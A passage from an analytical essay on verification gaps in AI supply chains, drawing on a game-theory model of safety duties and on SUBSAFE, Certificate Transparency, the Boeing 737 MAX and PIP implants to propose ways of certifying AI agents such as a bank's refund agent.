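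In the simplest example, revenue equals s, the developer's effort costs d² and the specialist's costs (s − d)². If the companies split the revenue equally, the developer earns s/2 − d² and the specialist earns s/2 − (s − d)². Each company stops adding effort when a little more would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The model gives the following results.

| Minimum safety required | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
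|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rule in the second row makes the product less safe than no rule. The developer knows that the specialist must now reach 0.49 anyway, so it stops investing in safety to save money. The specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit but still prefers that to leaving the market. With an equal split, the equations imply that any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and the worst of these cuts safety by about a quarter. A lower minimum changes nothing, and one above 0.5 can't backfire because it requires more than the companies would have provided voluntarily.

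Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule on the specialist alone backfires for every division of revenue in which both companies get a share. They also prove that requiring both companies to invest slightly more than they would voluntarily can increase safety and both companies' profits. Each company would like to invest more if it could be sure the other would too, and the law provides that assurance. In the third row, safety doubles and both earn more.

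A version of the model in which companies choose both safety and performance produced similar patterns. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 cases of it, varying only the rules and the division of revenue while keeping costs and total revenue the same. The patterns therefore hold across many rules in one imaginary market, but the cases provide little evidence of how often real markets resemble it.

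The model also leaves out most of what makes verification hard. It assumes that safety is a single number everyone can see, that customers pay more for it, that the regulator detects every violation, and that the specialist can make up for anything the developer neglects. A real integrator may not know that the weights contain a dangerous ability, and may be unable to fix it however much it spends. Nobody has yet shown that a developer reduced its testing because the law put a duty on its customers.

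Even so, the model points to a risk in laws that put their main duties on the seller of the finished product, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. If standards for the seller are low and the developer has few duties of its own, the developer can rely on its customers' tests in place of its own. In the model, strong duties on both companies would remove this incentive, provided that regulators can tell whether each company meets them.

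### Measuring what each checker adds

A second checker is worth having if it can find faults that the first would miss, and if it would notice and answer for its own failure to look. The experiments suggest two easy ways to encourage this: recording each checker's results separately, and having the second checker finish before seeing the first one's verdict. Thompson's overseer is also worth having, because making sure that a test takes place is different work from running it. By contrast, two companies are in the position of Diekmann's volunteers if each may read the same logs but neither has to report having done so.

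A company can plant faults to find out which kind of arrangement it has. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert, and Bunn wanted nuclear sites to use mock attacks to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance. The bank could pay testers to make 100 fake split-refund claims a year from accounts it owns. The software firm would monitor the agent's tool calls, the bank's staff would compare the ledger with the approval log, and neither would know which claims were fake.

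If each caught 80 of the 100 and worked independently, about four would get past both. If 15 got past both, the two checks would share a blind spot, and the bank should look for a different method before paying for a third checker of the same kind. If the software firm caught 80 alone but only 60 after the bank's staff joined in, it would probably be leaving the work to them. The bank could then require a separate report from each and name the person who must act if either report is missing.

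## Which arrangements closed such gaps in other industries, and which did not

AI supply chains are too new for anyone to know whether separate reports and named overseers prevent harm over many years, but other industries have longer records. New arrangements seem to have closed verification gaps for submarines and website certificates, while existing arrangements left gaps open for an airliner and a breast implant. Four questions help to compare these cases: what went unchecked and between whom, what evidence had to pass between the parties, who could refuse to go ahead, and how measured outcomes changed.

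### Thresher's untested joints

On April 10, 1963, the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. According to testimony to Congress (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003), the submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the tests didn't delay the vessel. About 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints overall, but the submarine still went to sea.

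The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface. Experts still debate this sequence, according to *H-019-3* (Cox, 2018), a history of submarine accidents by the director of the Navy's history office. Some argue that a leak at that depth would have made a noise that the recordings don't contain.

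Whatever the exact cause, investigators found serious faults in how the Navy checked its submarines. Leveson (2011) reports in *Engineering a Safer World* that records of the work and materials were incomplete or missing. The shipyard had evidence of a dangerous defect, and the Navy had the power to keep the submarine in port, but no rule required it to do so when such evidence existed.

### A record for every part

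The Navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, 54 days after the loss. The program covers only keeping water out of the submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Leveson thinks this narrow scope made such strict rules practical and acceptable.

For the parts that matter to those two things, certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning a statement of fact about a product or service based on observations, measurements or tests that someone can verify. Workers sign records of their welds, materials and tests. Without the record there is no certification, however well they did the work. SUBSAFE doesn't use probabilistic estimates of risk, because they usually can't be verified.

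The program also divides authority among three groups. A program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety office runs SUBSAFE and checks that both comply. Sullivan told Congress that any of the three can stop a certification until its concern is resolved.

A certificate doesn't stay valid if the submarine changes. Before anyone works on a certified part, a procedure called re-entry control requires a document that identifies the work and the standards it must meet. The people who authorize, perform and certify the work sign the document, and the part has to pass its tests again.

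SUBSAFE audits partly address Thompson's conflict between independence and knowledge. A typical team has 20 to 30 people, about 80% of them from other SUBSAFE facilities, who know the work well but don't answer to the managers they are auditing. Since 1986, teams have audited headquarters too.

That change followed a review in the mid-1980s, which found that past success had made people complacent. Some had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. The program had weakened without losing a submarine, so counting losses would not have revealed the problem.

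### How much the loss record proves

Sullivan counted 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and no SUBSAFE-certified submarine lost since. Leveson counted 15 earlier losses. Both comparisons exaggerate SUBSAFE's effect, because most of the early losses happened before 1945, and many had causes the program doesn't address, such as collisions.

The Naval History and Heritage Command lists four commissioned submarines that sank by accident after the Second World War. One was destroyed by a fire and battery explosions in 1949, and another sank after a collision in 1958. The other two were Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968. Scorpion wasn't certified, because the Navy had deferred its SUBSAFE inspections to shorten an overhaul. Leveson thinks one of Scorpion's own torpedoes most likely exploded, which SUBSAFE wouldn't have prevented, but Cox writes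 that investigators never reached a definite conclusion.

Of these four, only Thresher was clearly the kind of loss SUBSAFE was meant to prevent. There was therefore one such loss in the 18 years before the program and none among certified submarines in the 55 years to 2018. This count alone is weak evidence that SUBSAFE reduced the risk, because even if the risk had never changed, a single loss in those 73 years would have had about a one in four chance of falling in the first 18.

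An accident in 2005 is more informative. The submarine San Francisco hit an underwater mountain head-on, which killed one sailor and wrecked the front of the vessel. SUBSAFE certifies that a submarine can keep water out and surface in an emergency, and the San Francisco did both. Its pressure hull didn't flood, its emergency system worked, and it returned to port under its own power.

### Steel tests that a supplier falsified

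SUBSAFE's evidence can also be false. For 32 years, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma falsified strength and toughness tests on steel for submarine hulls, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). She falsified results for more than 240 batches, about half of the castings the foundry produced for the Navy, and the steel went into 30 submarines.

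A laboratory employee noticed the altered test cards in 2017. The company, Bradken, told the Navy about the discrepancies but then misleadingly suggested that fraud wasn't the cause. The Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* reports that the company admitted in the settlement that this hindered the Navy's investigation.

The false cards looked like objective quality evidence. They listed a test, a result and a responsible person, and someone could have verified them by testing the steel again. For three decades, nobody seems to have repeated enough of the tests to expose the fraud. A rule that requires records therefore also needs to require someone outside the supplier to repeat a sample of the tests.

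### DigiNotar and the false Google certificate

When a browser opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that web address. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements. Browsers trust many authorities, and in 2011 almost any of them could sign for any address. This is Varian's weakest-effort case, because an attacker needed only one poorly protected authority.

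That year an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the investigation carried out for the Dutch government. The intruder entered the network on June 17, issued the first false certificate on July 10, and gained control of all eight servers that managed certificates. DigiNotar noticed on July 19 and canceled the false certificates it knew about. By the end of the month, it believed it had contained the problem.

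It had missed a certificate for Google's domain, which an attacker used for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. The certificate's contents became public only on August 28, seven weeks after the intruder's first success.

Google could have recognized the certificate as false immediately, but it couldn't see what DigiNotar had signed. DigiNotar couldn't reconstruct what it had signed either, because it kept its logs on the servers the intruder had broken into, and the intruder had tampered with them. Investigators identified 531 false certificates and couldn't rule out others. Browser makers had to reject everything DigiNotar had issued, and the company went bankrupt, according to De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)*.

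### How Certificate Transparency works

Engineers at Google responded with a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, set out its second version. In practice the system works roughly as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry. The authority usually puts the timestamps in the certificate.
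3. The browser refuses a certificate that comes without enough valid timestamps.
4. The website's owner, or a service working for it, searches the logs for certificates in its name.
5. If the owner finds one it didn't request, it asks the authority to cancel it. Browser makers can stop trusting an authority that behaves badly.

The logs have to make secret changes difficult, or they would have the same weakness as DigiNotar's, so they use a structure called a Merkle tree. The log calculates a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of every entry. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. A change to any old entry would change that final hash.

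This also means that checking takes little work. Proving that a log with n entries contains a certificate takes at most about log₂ n fingerprints, or 30 for a billion certificates, and anyone can recalculate the log's final fingerprint from them. Proving that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged, takes at most one more.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. Chrome reduces this risk by requiring timestamps from the logs of at least two organizations.

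The logs make it hard to use a false certificate secretly, though an authority can still sign one. This depends on browsers requiring certificates to be logged. Chrome began to require logging for all new public certificates after April 2018, Apple followed that October, and Firefox added the requirement on desktop computers in 2025. If an authority skips the logs, most visitors' browsers will now reject its certificates.

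### What the logs brought to light

In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for its own domain that it had never requested. Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it during internal testing four days before Google announced the discovery. DigiNotar's false certificate had gone undetected for seven weeks, but one comparison isn't enough to establish how much faster detection became.

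Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more by searching the logs for a few minutes, and Symantec then reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. In 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer found another group in the logs. Chrome phased out trust in Symantec's old certificates by October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

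Nobody knows how many false certificates authorities issued before the logs existed, so the rates before and after can't be compared. The measured improvement is in detection, which still depends on someone checking the logs. In September 2025, the internet company Cloudflare disclosed that a Croatian authority, Fina, had issued 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public lookup service. The first dated from February 2024. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring had missed them, partly because it didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses.

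Hiring a monitoring service doesn't completely solve this problem. Bingyu Li and colleagues tested such services in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019) and found that none could guarantee a complete list of a site's certificates.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do much of their own certification. Selected employees, still paid by the manufacturer, examine and approve designs on the FAA's behalf, so the FAA does not have to employ specialists in every part of an airliner. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50.

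Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which could push the plane's nose down automatically when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the airflow. The original version worked only in unusual high-speed maneuvers and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit on each movement of the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and dropped one of the two required signals. After these changes, a single faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly.

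Knowledge of this change didn't reach everyone who needed it. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed said they did not. The training officials had agreed, at Boeing's request, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The same year, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had used a simulator to test pilots' responses to an unintended MCAS movement, but hadn't simulated the sensor failure that could cause it. That failure would also set off several alarms, so the pilots in the test faced an easier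 problem than the pilots in the two crashes.

Some people inside Boeing had a warning. According to the final report of the House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator test and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't report it to the agency.

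Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash. Its own analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, so missing information doesn't explain the whole failure.

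Congress changed aircraft certification in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees can be fined. The FAA can't delegate its review of a new critical feature until it has examined the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

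Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether this works. In 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate but didn't eliminate them. That January, a panel covering an unused door opening had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight. Workers had removed it at the factory and put it back without four bolts, and Boeing had no record of the removal. The reforms to design approval mostly didn't address manufacturing faults like this one. SUBSAFE's re-entry control is meant to prevent that kind of undocumented work.

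### PIP's breast implants

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies check many medical devices before sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved the design documents for PIP's breast implants and inspected its quality system.

PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in the approved design. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. The inspectors never examined the company's purchasing records or tested an implant. If they had compared the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made, the fraud should have been obvious. The equivalent check in the bank example is comparing the ledger with the approval log.

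France's medical regulator found the silicone in an inspection in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP's implants. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that 15–30% of the implants failed within ten years, compared with 10–14% for other brands. It found no evidence that the silicone itself posed a long-term threat to health.

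PIP had gone into liquidation, so patients sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the law didn't generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

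This rule was weak against a competent fraud, because the checks most likely to uncover evidence became compulsory only after evidence had appeared. Germany's federal court rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's claim later in 2017, while the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. PIP's insurer had limited its coverage to operations in France, and the Court of Justice allowed that limit in 2020. Many victims elsewhere couldn't rely on the manufacturer's insurance as a result, a problem that strict liability alone wouldn't have solved.

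The European Commission had already recommended stronger inspections in 2013, including unannounced visits and comparisons of raw materials with finished products. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years and tests of sampled devices. These rules address what TÜV Rheinland missed, but manufacturers still pay the notified bodies that audit them, and no one has yet measured well how much fraud the rules prevent.

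### When missing evidence stops the process

| Case | What went unchecked | Evidence that had to pass | Who could refuse | What changed in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | The shipyard and the Navy sent Thresher to sea without testing most of its joints | Since 1963, a signed, verifiable record for each certified part | Any one of three separate authorities | No certified submarine has sunk, but there are few earlier losses to compare |
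| Certificate Transparency | Website owners couldn't see what authorities signed in their names | An entry in public logs | Browsers, automatically | Owners can find false certificates, sometimes within days; nobody knows the earlier rate |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing and the FAA didn't test how pilots would handle MCAS after a sensor failure | Safety analyses that Boeing wrote and its employees often approved | The FAA, and Boeing employees acting for it | 346 people died; the effect of the 2020 reform isn't measurable yet |
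| PIP implants | TÜV Rheinland didn't check which gel was in the implants | Documents and what PIP showed during announced visits | TÜV Rheinland, which PIP paid | PIP's implants failed more often than others; the effect of the new rules is unknown |

All four arrangements gave somebody the power to refuse, but they differ most in how they treat missing evidence. A submarine without the right records doesn't get its certificate, and most browsers reject a website certificate without timestamps, even if nobody suspects a problem. With the 737 MAX and PIP, approval continued unless someone found a reason to object, and the manufacturer largely controlled whether anyone could find one.

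In SUBSAFE and Certificate Transparency, the two successes, the evidence also came from the item in use and reached someone who could act on it. A SUBSAFE record describes a specific part of a specific submarine, and Certificate Transparency logs contain the certificates that browsers will see. TÜV Rheinland, however, examined documents that didn't match most of the implants PIP made. Both successes also require new evidence after a change. SUBSAFE checks again after each repair, and every new certificate needs its own log entry. MCAS changed greatly without a new review by everyone concerned.

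The number of checkers doesn't distinguish the arrangements that worked from those that failed. Leveson describes the loss of an $800 million American military satellite in 1999, after someone entered a constant as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The prime contractor had its own quality staff, another company independently verified the flight software, a third monitored the work, and the government oversaw the contract. Signs of the error appeared before launch, but nobody understood them well enough to stop the launch.

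Four well-known cases can't prove that these conditions cause success. The Navy is a single customer that can give orders, and a few browser makers control access to almost every website visitor. Their power may explain as much of their success as their rules do. The FAA's decision not to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash also shows that good evidence has little effect if the party with the power to refuse is reluctant to use it.

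### What carries over to AI

An AI agent is harder to verify than a submarine, which has fixed specifications, or a certificate, which is a small file that either has the owner's permission or doesn't. The agent can respond to an unlimited variety of messages, and its behavior may change whenever someone updates one of its components. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that standard safety methods work fairly easily when technical knowledge is complete, and that the difficulty lies in systems where it isn't. Their example is the Space Shuttle, which had more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among just over 4,000 critical components. An AI product could easily accumulate a similar number of waivers.

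SUBSAFE's definition of evidence also applies fairly well to AI agents. "The agent is 99.9% safe" wouldn't qualify, because nobody can verify it. "In 30,000 test conversations with this configuration, the agent never refunded more than $200 without approval" would qualify if the bank kept the transcripts and someone else could repeat the test. Such a test supports only a statistical conclusion, whereas an inspector can measure a particular weld, but the transcripts still record what happened.

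The narrow scope also carries over to AI. The bank can limit certification to refunds and list everything that affects them: the weights, the serving software, the instructions, the refund tool and the policy documents. It can't do this for "harmful advice", which could arise in any conversation and which no list of tests would cover. This kind of certification therefore suits rules with clear violations better than open-ended behavior.

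Frequent updates need not rule out recertification, because a computer can repeat thousands of refund conversations overnight, whereas recertifying a submarine takes inspectors, a shipyard and sea trials. Re-entry control could work almost automatically if each change canceled the agent's permission to use the refund tool until the agent passed the tests again. Detecting the changes is harder, since the cloud company controls the serving software.

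Public logs could help with that. Laurie and colleagues note that their mechanism could record any kind of binary data, so a host could log a fingerprint of each version of its weights and serving software without revealing them. Secure chips could confirm which version was running, within the limits described earlier. But Google could tell immediately that it hadn't requested Thawte's certificate, while a bank that sees a new fingerprint learns only that the weights or software have changed. The bank would know when to test, but it would still have to run the test.

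The power to refuse is harder to transfer. A bank can't threaten a large cloud company the way Chrome could threaten Symantec. Moonshot's Kimi Vendor Verifier publishes hosts' scores, but nothing makes customers' software reject a host that fails. The bank does control its own money, so its payment system could reject any refund from an agent whose current configuration has no passing test on file, and staff could handle those claims until it does. The cloud company would only have to provide a reliable way to identify the version. The bank would also need someone who isn't responsible for the agent's costs to decide on exceptions, because a week of manual refunds would create pressure to grant one.

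The PIP and foundry cases show that a supplier's evidence needs to be checked without warning. The bank could do this with the fake refund claims suggested earlier. That would be easier than inspecting a factory because the testers wouldn't have to enter anyone's premises. Unannounced checks would also be important under the EU's AI Act, which lets providers of most high-risk systems in Annex III carry out their own conformity assessments without a notified body.

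Certificate Transparency worked partly because the people it protected could watch the logs and had a reason to. In many uses of AI, the people affected can't monitor the system this way. A rejected job applicant can't see how the software treated other applicants, and a patient doesn't know that a sepsis alarm didn't go off. The employer or hospital would have to compare outcomes on their behalf, and a regulator would have to allow continued use of the tool only if it received the results.
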